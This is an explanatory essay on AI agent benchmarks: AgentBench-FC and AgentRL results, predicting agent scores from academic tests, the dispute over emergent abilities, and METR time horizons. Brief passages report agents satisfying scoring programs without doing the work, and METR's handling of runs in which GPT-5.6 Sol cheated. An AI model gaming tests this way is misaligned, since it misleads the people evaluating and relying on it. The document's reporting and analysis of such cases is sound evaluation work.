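Later work often uses a revised test called AgentBench-FC (for "function calling"), in which the model fills in a structured request for a named tool instead of writing its action as free text. Most current agents work this way. *AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) converted five of the environments to this format and dropped the card game, the puzzles and web browsing. The overall score is the unweighted average of the five success rates. The paper mainly presents a method for training agents by reinforcement learning on all five environments together. The second-to-last column in this table is web shopping.

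| Model | Household | Database | Knowledge graph | Operating system | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 54.3% | 49.3% | 38.5% | 27.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.4% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 34.5% | 33.7% | 52.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 69.0% | 68.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 38.3% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, before training | 32.1% | 55.8% | 33.8% | 37.0% | 27.5% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, after training | 94.5% | 70.4% | 77.0% | 51.7% | 58.6% | 70.4% |
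| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 92.4% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 40.5% | 52.1% | 60.0% |

These scores are not comparable with the originals, because the prompts, the way models take actions and the weighting have all changed. GPT-4 scored 78% on housework in the original test and GPT-5 scored 65.4% in the new one, but this does not show that OpenAI's models became worse at housework. The shopping score fell from 61.1 to 33.7, but the original figure gives partial credit and the new one is a success rate.

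Most strikingly, a model with 3 billion parameters beat GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues had trained it for more than a thousand steps in the five environments used for the test, on the same kinds of tasks, whereas the commercial models had only their instructions and, on the knowledge graph, one worked example. This shows that reinforcement learning can teach a small model to do well in familiar environments, but it is little evidence that the small model is the better agent elsewhere.

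An experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model suggests how narrow such gains can be. Zhang and colleagues trained one copy on each environment alone.

| Qwen2.5 14B | Household | Database | Knowledge graph | Operating system | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.7% | 48.4% | 35.3% | 26.0% | 17.6% | 27.2% |
| Trained on household tasks only | 89.7% | 49.7% | 22.3% | 33.7% | 15.9% | 42.3% |
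| Trained on shopping only | 0.0% | 57.9% | 30.7% | 40.1% | 60.3% | 37.8% |
| Trained on all five | 91.5% | 72.2% | 72.8% | 43.6% | 58.5% | 67.7% |

Training on household tasks raised the household score by 81 points but slightly lowered the average of the other four scores. The overall score still rose by 15 points, and a reader who saw only that number might mistake it for a general improvement. Training on shopping tasks alone eliminated the model's limited ability to do household tasks.

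Training on all five environments at once gave much better results, but the gains transferred only modestly to a separate test. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 33 points on AgentBench-FC but only 1.5 points, from 59.9% to 61.4%, on BFCL-v3, which measures how well models call functions. Gains this different would be hard to explain if both tests measured one underlying ability, unless BFCL-v3 was very insensitive to improvement at that level. More likely, much of the 33-point gain came from learning these particular environments.

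Format problems also occurred with function calling. The 7-billion-parameter model failed to produce valid tool calls in the household environment, so Zhang and colleagues gave it a worked example at test time. With that example and after training, it scored 91.5%.

The trained model's 70.4% still ranked first in a June 2026 copy of Steel.dev's *AgentBench* leaderboard. Steel.dev warns that people submit their own results, and that entries are not always verified, or comparable when they used different versions of the harness. Models improved greatly on other tests between October 2025 and June 2026, so the score probably stayed first because few developers were still submitting results.

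### Predicting agent scores from academic tests

If a model's score on tests like MMLU predicted its score as an agent, researchers would have less need for expensive agent tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) looks for such a relation across about 100 publicly available models.

Researchers usually study how performance changes with scale by training a series of models of different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead used existing models. This is difficult because some developers get more ability than others from the same amount of computing power. They proposed describing each model by a few underlying abilities, inferred from its results on standard benchmarks such as MMLU. A common way to infer such abilities is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination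 of scores on which the models differ most, then the combination that captures the most of the remaining differences, and so on. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, two or three combinations can replace a long list of scores.

The second step relates those abilities to performance on a harder task. The relation is an S-shaped curve, like the logistic formula in the first section but with several abilities in place of one:

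p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + b)))

Each S is an ability, each w is the weight of that ability for the task, and b reflects how easy the task is. Researchers can fit the weights on weaker models and then check whether the curve correctly predicts a stronger model's performance.

Ruan and colleagues report that non-agentic benchmarks precisely predict the agent performance of models such as GPT-4, and that small models are enough to predict several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large ones. If GPT-4's results on ordinary tests already implied an AgentBench score of about 4.01, the wide gap between that score and 2.32 was not a jump relative to those tests. In that case, GPT-4 was a better model, and the steep part of the curve made the difference look larger.

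Even a very strong correlation of this kind doesn't show that MMLU measures the ability to act. Larger models with better training data tend to improve at both exams and agent tasks, so the scores could rise together even if the skills had little in common. For the same reason, a developer who raised a model's MMLU score by training it on exam questions should not expect it to become a better agent.

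The correlation also reflects only the models that developers had built by 2024. Zhang and colleagues raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on AgentBench-FC from 37% to 70% by training it in the benchmark's own environments. A prediction based on academic tests would miss almost all of that gain unless the training also greatly raised the model's scores on those tests, which seems unlikely given how little its BFCL-v3 score changed. This kind of training has since become a standard way to improve agents, and the more developers differ in how much of it they do, the less accurately academic test scores can predict their agents' performance.

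Even among the older models, some with similar exam results had very different agent scores. On the secret questions of MMLU-CF, the test built to replace MMLU, Llama 2 70B was only six points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. On AgentBench it scored 0.78, about a third of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 2.32. If AgentBench scores rise steeply with ability, a small difference in ability could produce a gap that large. Alternatively, Llama may have been bad at following instructions, as Liu and colleagues suspected.

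Scores in individual environments are even harder to predict. Claude 1.3 scored 25% on web browsing, but its successor, Claude 2, scored 0%. Claude 2 did better than Claude 1.3 in most of the other environments, and even random choices from a short list of options should occasionally be right. Most likely, Claude 2's replies didn't match what the harness was built to accept, a problem that couldn't have been predicted from exam scores.

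## The experiments on emergent abilities

When developers trained language models in a range of sizes, they kept finding tasks on which the small models scored near chance and the largest scored well above it. For example, GPT-3's MMLU scores stayed near 25% until the largest version reached 43.9%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such cases and calls an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of score against scale (parameters or training computation, which usually grow together), the line stays near chance up to some point and then rises well above it.

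One of their graphs covers arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 scored close to zero at every size below 13 billion parameters, where its score rose sharply. LaMDA, a family of Google models, showed the same pattern, but with the rise at 68 billion.

Another graph covers Word in Context, a test in which the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. No version of GPT-3 beat guessing, and neither did Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained with more computation. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault and suggested trying a different one. Google later trained PaLM without that change, and its 540-billion-parameter version, which took about eight times as much computation as GPT-3, scored well above chance. This is the stronger of the two examples because experts had seen the flat part of the curve and misjudged what would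 come next.

Many of the other examples come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many researchers. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of them by hand. They labelled 67 as emergent and 58 as smoothly improving. No model beat chance on 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, often because the results were too noisy. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Arithmetic and mathematics, the source of some of the earliest examples, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks.

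### What Wei and colleagues left open

Wei and colleagues claimed that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and that further scaling might produce more of them. They left the cause open and thought that the same ability could appear at different sizes in different models. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

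Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring caused the apparent jumps. An all-or-nothing metric gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, so it can hide gradual improvement. On six BIG-bench tasks, the probability that small models gave to the correct answer rose with model size even while their scores stayed at chance level. But on three tasks that required models to write out an answer, scores rose sharply even under metrics that give partial credit. They concluded that scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

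### How steady improvement can look sudden

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring explains much more than this. Their argument starts from the observation that a model's average error per token falls smoothly as the model grows. They illustrate this with a power law:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants, with α negative so that the loss falls as N rises. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct token, so that probability is p = exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N rises.

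The next premise is about the metric. Exact match, a common all-or-nothing metric, gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. If the answer has k tokens and the model's chance of getting each one right does not depend on the others, the chance of a point is

p × p × … × p = p^k

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives the following scores:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
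|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

An exact-match score can jump even when a model improves gradually, because every token in the answer must be correct. For a ten-token answer, raising accuracy per token from 50% to 80% adds only 11 points to the score, but raising it from 80% to 95% adds 49.

The rise looks even sharper because a model with a true score of 0.1% will probably get zero on a small test, and because developers train so few large models that a graph may have no points in the range where the score climbs.

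Some published results show how much the calculation can change the picture. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, cite exact-match scores for three-digit addition of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If every answer had three digits and the model were equally likely to get each one right, its accuracy per digit would be about 22%, 43% and 93%. For each doubling in size, the exact-match score rose by about 6 points between the first two models and by 19 between the last two, which looks like an acceleration. Accuracy per digit rose by 19 points per doubling and then by 13, a slight slowdown. (This is only a rough conversion, since some sums have four digits and a token can cover more than one digit.)

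The conversion also assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they aren't. A model with 90% accuracy per token gets 35% of ten-token answers right if its errors are independent. If it gets every token wrong in some answers and every token right in the rest, it gets 90% of answers right. The exact-match score would then rise as smoothly as accuracy per token, and the argument could not explain a sharp rise.

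### Changing the metric

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Exact-match scores on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. Schaeffer and colleagues found steady improvement when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

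With more test questions, even the smallest model's exact-match score was above chance. Scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This is evidence that the formula's assumption of independence was a tolerable approximation for these tasks.

Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9724 and the model answers 2724, its answer is wrong by only one token but off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to use edit distance to judge how accurate a model's arithmetic is. But Schaeffer and colleagues use it to track errors per token, so the size of the numerical error doesn't matter.

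Berti and colleagues also point out that the graph with the extra test questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. They are right that this is a large improvement. Whether it was predictable is a separate question, and four models provide little evidence on it, especially as the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-bench, which has 39 preferred metrics. Using labels that Wei had assigned by hand, they found emergent abilities under only four of them. Exact match and multiple-choice grade, the latter of which is also used to score MMLU, together accounted for more than 92% of the cases. BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, so if the abilities had appeared suddenly, we would expect sharp rises under other metrics too. However, the 92% would be more informative if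 compared with the share of smoothly improving tasks that use the same two metrics. If that share were also about 92%, the choice of metric would explain little.

With so many possible comparisons, a few would probably show a sharp rise by chance, which is another reason for caution. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 families of models give some 88,000 combinations, though Schaeffer and colleagues put the number at about a million.

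### The harder case of multiple choice

A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so multiplying errors can't explain a sharp rise in scores on these questions. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute such rises to the cut-off in the metric. If the probability of the correct option rises from 24% to 26%, that option may overtake the others, and the score on the question goes from 0 to 1. But a test averages over many questions, so its score rises sharply only if many of them go from wrong to right at about the same model size. The explanation therefore depends on this happening, which it doesn't for long answers.

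To test whether the choice of metric produced the apparent jumps, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored several BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA had shown sudden improvement. The sharp rises disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answers (lower is better).

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reply that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a better model. Suppose each question on a test has four options, and each option is correct equally often. A model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second score is twice as good, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. Smooth improvement from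 1.5 to 0.75 could therefore come from a model becoming less overconfident while still guessing.

Du and colleagues believe that only the largest LaMDA model beat the guessing baseline on the four tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted. This depends on their assumption about how the published scores were scaled, so it isn't certain. But Wei and colleagues had already found a similar pattern on three multiple-choice tasks, where the probabilities of right and wrong answers changed together as models grew, and separated only at a certain scale. A smooth curve for the right answer alone can hide the scale at which models start to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

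### Sharp curves on demand

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced sharp rises in the scores of image models, in which nobody had reported emergent abilities. In one experiment, they trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the score rose abruptly. In another, they had networks classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but the score rose sharply if a network had to classify several characters correctly to get any credit.

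These experiments prove that a metric can create the appearance of an emergent ability, but they can't show that this happened in any particular language model. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that nothing in the paper should be taken to mean that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. In an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Schaeffer made a stronger claim than the evidence supports: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

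### Thresholds in training loss

Du and colleagues also looked for emergent abilities by plotting test scores against training loss rather than model size. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. It depends on the amount of training data as well as on model size, so it is arguably a better measure of how much a model has learned.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports on more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, that were trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested on 12 datasets. On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily as soon as the loss began to fall. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about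 2.2, which means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%, and then began to rise.

Du and colleagues also found the threshold on the two exams when they used continuous metrics, including the Brier score compared with the correct baseline for guessing. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't fully explain the threshold on MMLU. Models of different sizes scored about the same once they reached the same loss, so a small model trained on enough data could acquire an ability that a larger one lacked.

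However, Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" below a loss of 2.2, so the threshold marks a bend in the curve rather than a jump. The 2.2 figure applies only to these models, because loss depends on the training text and how the developer divides it into tokens. Berti and colleagues also cite later work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in their abilities, so loss doesn't fully determine ability.

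### Training runs that split into two groups

Most scaling graphs show only one training run at each model size, because large runs are expensive. But a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data are random, and both depend on a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025; not the team that built MMLU-CF) studied what happens when only the seed changes.

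Researchers trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups. One group had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and the other mostly failed.

An average over many training runs can rise smoothly even when individual models show a jump. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%, and that the share of successful runs rises with model size from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises evenly, from 13.5% to 30.5%, 47.5%, 64.5% and 81.5%, but every individual model scores either 5% or 90%. A developer who trains one model at each size will see a leap from 5% to 90% at some point, and where it comes depends partly on luck.

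The real results were similar. As models grew, the most common score jumped, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where highly successful runs suddenly appeared, though most runs didn't succeed until the models were larger.

To check whether exact match had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any token in the answer. Both groups remained. This is a better reply to the metric argument than most, because it shows that models trained in the same way can differ sharply in what they have learned.

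A second experiment used MMLU. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took existing Qwen2.5 models, reset part of the final layers to random values, and trained them further with 80 different seeds. When MMLU made up 5% of the new training data, most of the half-billion-parameter models scored near 0%. With 10% MMLU data, they split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or more. With more than 20%, all of them scored around or above chance. Models three times the size reached that level with 10%.

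A score near 0% is worse than guessing, which means the models had not learned to reply with one of the four options. Much of the split therefore reflected differences in answer format, as many failures on AgentBench do, rather than in academic knowledge. The experiment supports the claim that training can have two distinct outcomes, but it is weaker evidence that a large model suddenly acquires knowledge or reasoning.

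### The dispute since 2025

Other recent experiments have also found abrupt changes without all-or-nothing metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of these metrics and uses continuous measurements of the models' internal workings, but still reports discontinuous behaviour. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Gu and colleagues that mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. Models abruptly began to learn the biographies once they reached a certain size, and also once biographies made up a certain share of the data. Both changes were visible in the loss, which is continuous.

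Results from large collections of models look much smoother. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two sets of 1,186 and 4,569 models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks, including MMLU. This doesn't contradict the experiments with small models. If models from different developers acquire an ability at different sizes, a curve fitted to all of them will rise gradually even if each family improves abruptly.

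According to the survey, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell think both sides are wrong to rely on score curves, because no curve can show whether an ability is emergent in the sense that physicists and biologists use. Showing that would require finding a new mechanism inside the model that explains what it does and is simpler to describe than its individual parameters. Berti and colleagues largely agree, and note that most of the 137 emergent abilities on Wei's list have not been tested this way.

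*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, which seems right. All-or-nothing scoring can account for many published examples, especially those with long answers. Sudden learning also happens, at least in small models under controlled conditions. Nobody seems to have established how much each contributes to the sharp rises in the largest models, since repeating those training runs hundreds of times would be far too expensive.

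### Predicting a rise before it happens

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets the metric argument mainly as a claim about prediction. On this interpretation, all-or-nothing metrics are legitimate, but an ability that people can forecast with a continuous metric shouldn't count as emergent.

A curve that looks smooth afterwards can still have been hard to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed GPT-3's arithmetic when the largest model already existed. Someone making a forecast beforehand would have had to choose the right continuous metric, extend its curve to a much larger model and convert the result into a score.

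Small errors grow in that last step. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that a future model's accuracy per token will be between 95% and 99%. Its exact-match score could then be anywhere from 60% to 90% on ten-token answers, and anywhere from 0.6% to 37% on 100-token answers.

A forecaster can also try to measure the all-or-nothing score directly while it is still tiny. If the true rate is 0.1%, it takes about 10,000 attempts to see ten successes. PassUntil, one of several forecasting methods the survey lists, does this by sampling answers until one is correct. It works only if the small models succeed occasionally. If they are below a threshold like the one Du and colleagues found, their scores are no better than guessing, and a forecaster can't use them to predict where the improvement will begin.

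Random variation between training runs also makes forecasting harder. A developer usually trains a large model only once, so if runs split into successes and failures, even a perfect forecast of the average score would be misleading. The forecast would have to give the chance of success and the score of a successful run. Forecasts can still work, and Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's agent performance from weaker models. But success on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee that forecasts will work for abilities the weaker models lack entirely.

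### Ten steps in a row

For many purposes, the all-or-nothing score is what matters. An invoice total with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, even though its edit distance from the correct total is small. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want. A continuous metric is better for tracking how a model improves, while exact match may be better for deciding whether to use it.

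The same arithmetic applies to agents, and not only to badly formatted replies like those on AgentBench. Suppose an agent must get all ten steps right to process a refund, and its chance of success at each step is independent of the others. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 35% of refunds, and at 99% it completes 90%. The effect is greater on longer jobs, such as those METR uses to measure agents by how long a task takes a person.

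Real agents may do better or worse than these assumptions imply. An agent may notice a mistake and fix it. If the one in the example fixed half of its errors, its effective success rate per step would rise from 90% to 95%, and it would complete 60% of refunds. But a mistake can also make later steps harder, for instance if the agent opens the wrong customer's account and then trusts what it finds there. Multiplying the success rates of steps measured separately would then overestimate the success rate for the whole job.

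A company that requires 90% of refunds to go through correctly could not use the agent if it got 95% of steps right, but could use it at 99%, even if the agent had improved gradually.

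## METR's time horizon: measuring agents by task length

An agent has more chances to fail on a longer task, so one way to measure its ability is by the length of the tasks it can finish. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined an agent's 50% time horizon as the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. They estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that the horizon of the best agents had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

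The horizon describes how hard a task is, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might spend only 20 minutes on a task that takes a person two hours.

### From timed people to a horizon

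METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they try to complete each task as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or the time quality testers took.

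METR then uses a small separate set of tasks to choose a harness for the agent, and runs the agent six times on every task in the main set. A program scores each run. Staff also look for runs in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the work, and change the score where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

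p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the logistic formula from the first section, with log h as the agent's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty whether the task goes from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten.

That assumption seems to be wrong for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty changes with the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small gain in ability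 could move a model through most of the 2-to-30-minute range, which the chart would show as rapid growth.

### A scale that runs out of tasks

Unlike an MMLU score, which can't exceed 100%, a time horizon has no fixed maximum, because someone can always devise a longer task. Each task must be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem, is closer to what METR means by a long task.

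Long tasks are expensive to make and to time. A 100-hour task requires paying several skilled people for more than two weeks each, some of whom will fail the task. METR noted in a February 2026 progress report that most tasks in its original suite took people eight hours or less. Its larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, introduced in January 2026, has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of them.

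Once an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the data and has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. Suppose the curve's steepness is 0.6. The formula gives a horizon of 33 hours if the agent solves 70% of eight-hour tasks, and 81 hours if it solves 80%. With 31 long tasks, solving 80% instead of 70% means solving about three more tasks. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

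METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a time horizon can depend on scoring. METR reported horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for the same model, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as failures lowers the horizon, though the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes raises it by giving credit for work the model didn't do. The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest, a difference of over four and a half doublings, which would take more than a year even if the horizon doubled every three months.

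### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR has published horizons on two task suites, and in March 2026 it corrected an error in its curve-fitting. The error was in the regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values. METR found that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The table lists the three kinds of figure separately.

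| Model | Older suite, 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | | 3.5 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 60 minutes | |
| o3 | 92 minutes | | |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 214 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | | at least 16 hours |

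GPT-5's horizon rose by 56% between the first two columns, although the model hadn't changed. At the fastest rate METR has fitted, one doubling every 89 days, a rise of that size would take nearly two months. Anyone who compared GPT-5's old figure with a newer model's new one would wrongly attribute this gain to the newer model.

The margins of error have grown as well. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's interval in January 2026 was about 12 hours, 2.3 times the estimate. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026 but gave only a lower bound, so the chart can't settle the wider dispute about whether that model broke the trend.

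### Why the doubling time depends on the starting date

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, steady doubling looks like a straight line. The slope of METR's line depends on which models go into it. METR reported these results in January 2026, before the correction:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
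| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The correction should lengthen the recent doubling times slightly, because it lowered the newest models' horizons the most. Even so, forecasts that start from the same model will diverge quickly if they use different rows. After two years, the first row gives 13 times the original horizon, and the last row gives nearly 300 times.

People began to suspect an acceleration before METR changed its task suite. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt thought progress had sped up somewhat but saw no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4.

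A faster growth rate and a one-time jump are easy to confuse because they can produce the same horizon. Suppose the horizon has been doubling every six months and is one hour at month 0. In the first case below, it then starts doubling every three months. In the second, one model at month 3 has four times the expected horizon, and growth then continues at the old rate.

| Month | Old trend | Faster doubling | One jump at month 3 |
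|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 3 | 1.4 hours | 2 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 6 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 12 | 4 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |

At month 12, both are 12 months ahead of the old trend. With the faster rate, no single model stands out and the lead grows by a month every month, whereas after the jump the lead stays at 12 months. At month 24, the horizon would be 256 hours with the faster rate and 64 hours with the jump. Telling the two cases apart requires results from the months in between.

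In METR's 2025 paper, an exponential fitted the record since 2019 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising. METR also rejects a logistic curve, in which growth eventually levels off, because it has seen no slowing from which to estimate where the curve would flatten. That is reasonable for describing the past, but an exponential would not predict a slowdown that has yet to start.

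### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is a good test case because it surprised someone who had just made a forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at the time, about five hours. Within two months, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra decided that her forecast had been much too low.

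Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If we take the January figure of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew by a factor of 2.25. A doubling time of 89 days predicts a factor of 1.8 over that gap, so Opus 4.6 was about one month ahead of the recent trend. It was about five months ahead of a trend with a doubling time of 196 days.

But METR calculated Opus 4.5's figure before its correction and Opus 4.6's after it. If the correction would lower Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, then the horizon grew 2.8 times between the two models, and Opus 4.6 was about two months ahead of the recent trend. Using the older suite's 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 would also mean comparing results from different tasks.

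The interval for Opus 4.6 matters more than any of these adjustments. At the lower end, 5.3 hours, Opus 4.6 was no better than Opus 4.5 and two and a half months behind the recent trend, while at the upper end, 66 hours, it was eight months ahead. This comparison treats Opus 4.5's figure as exact. METR could probably measure the difference between the two models more precisely than either horizon, because the models attempted many of the same tasks and their errors are partly shared. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of their human times are guesses. Opus 4.6 was probably better than Opus 4.5, but these figures don't establish a jump.

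### Half the time and four times out of five

Few people would hand over a job to an agent that fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length of task at which the fitted curve gives an 80% chance of success. It is much shorter. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, set METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5 side by side, and METR's results for Opus 4.5 on the same older suite extend the comparison:

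| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% ÷ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon grew by about a third. On these figures, agents mostly improved by solving more long tasks some of the time, which helps little if someone needs 80% reliability. METR says that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. That may well be true over several years, and three models are too few to show otherwise, especially since a few failures on short tasks can shift the 80% horizon. Still, the five-hour figure for the 50% horizon would badly mislead a manager deciding which jobs to give Opus 4.5 unsupervised.

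Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple model of how success falls with length. Ord supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time that a task contains. Its chance of getting through the whole task is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is similar to multiplying the success rates of each step in the refund example, with minutes in place of steps.

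Ord found that this model fitted Kwa and colleagues' data well, even though it has only one parameter per agent. It predicts that every agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, because solving 2^(−t/h) = 0.8 gives t = 0.32h. The three ratios in the table are all lower, and Opus 4.5's is less than a third of the predicted 0.32.

The following table shows Opus 4.5's estimated success rate on tasks of different lengths, calculated in two ways. The first column of percentages uses METR's formula with a steepness of 0.58, which is implied by the model's two horizons. The second assumes a half-life of 289 minutes.

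| Length of task | METR's curve | Half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 30% | 6% |

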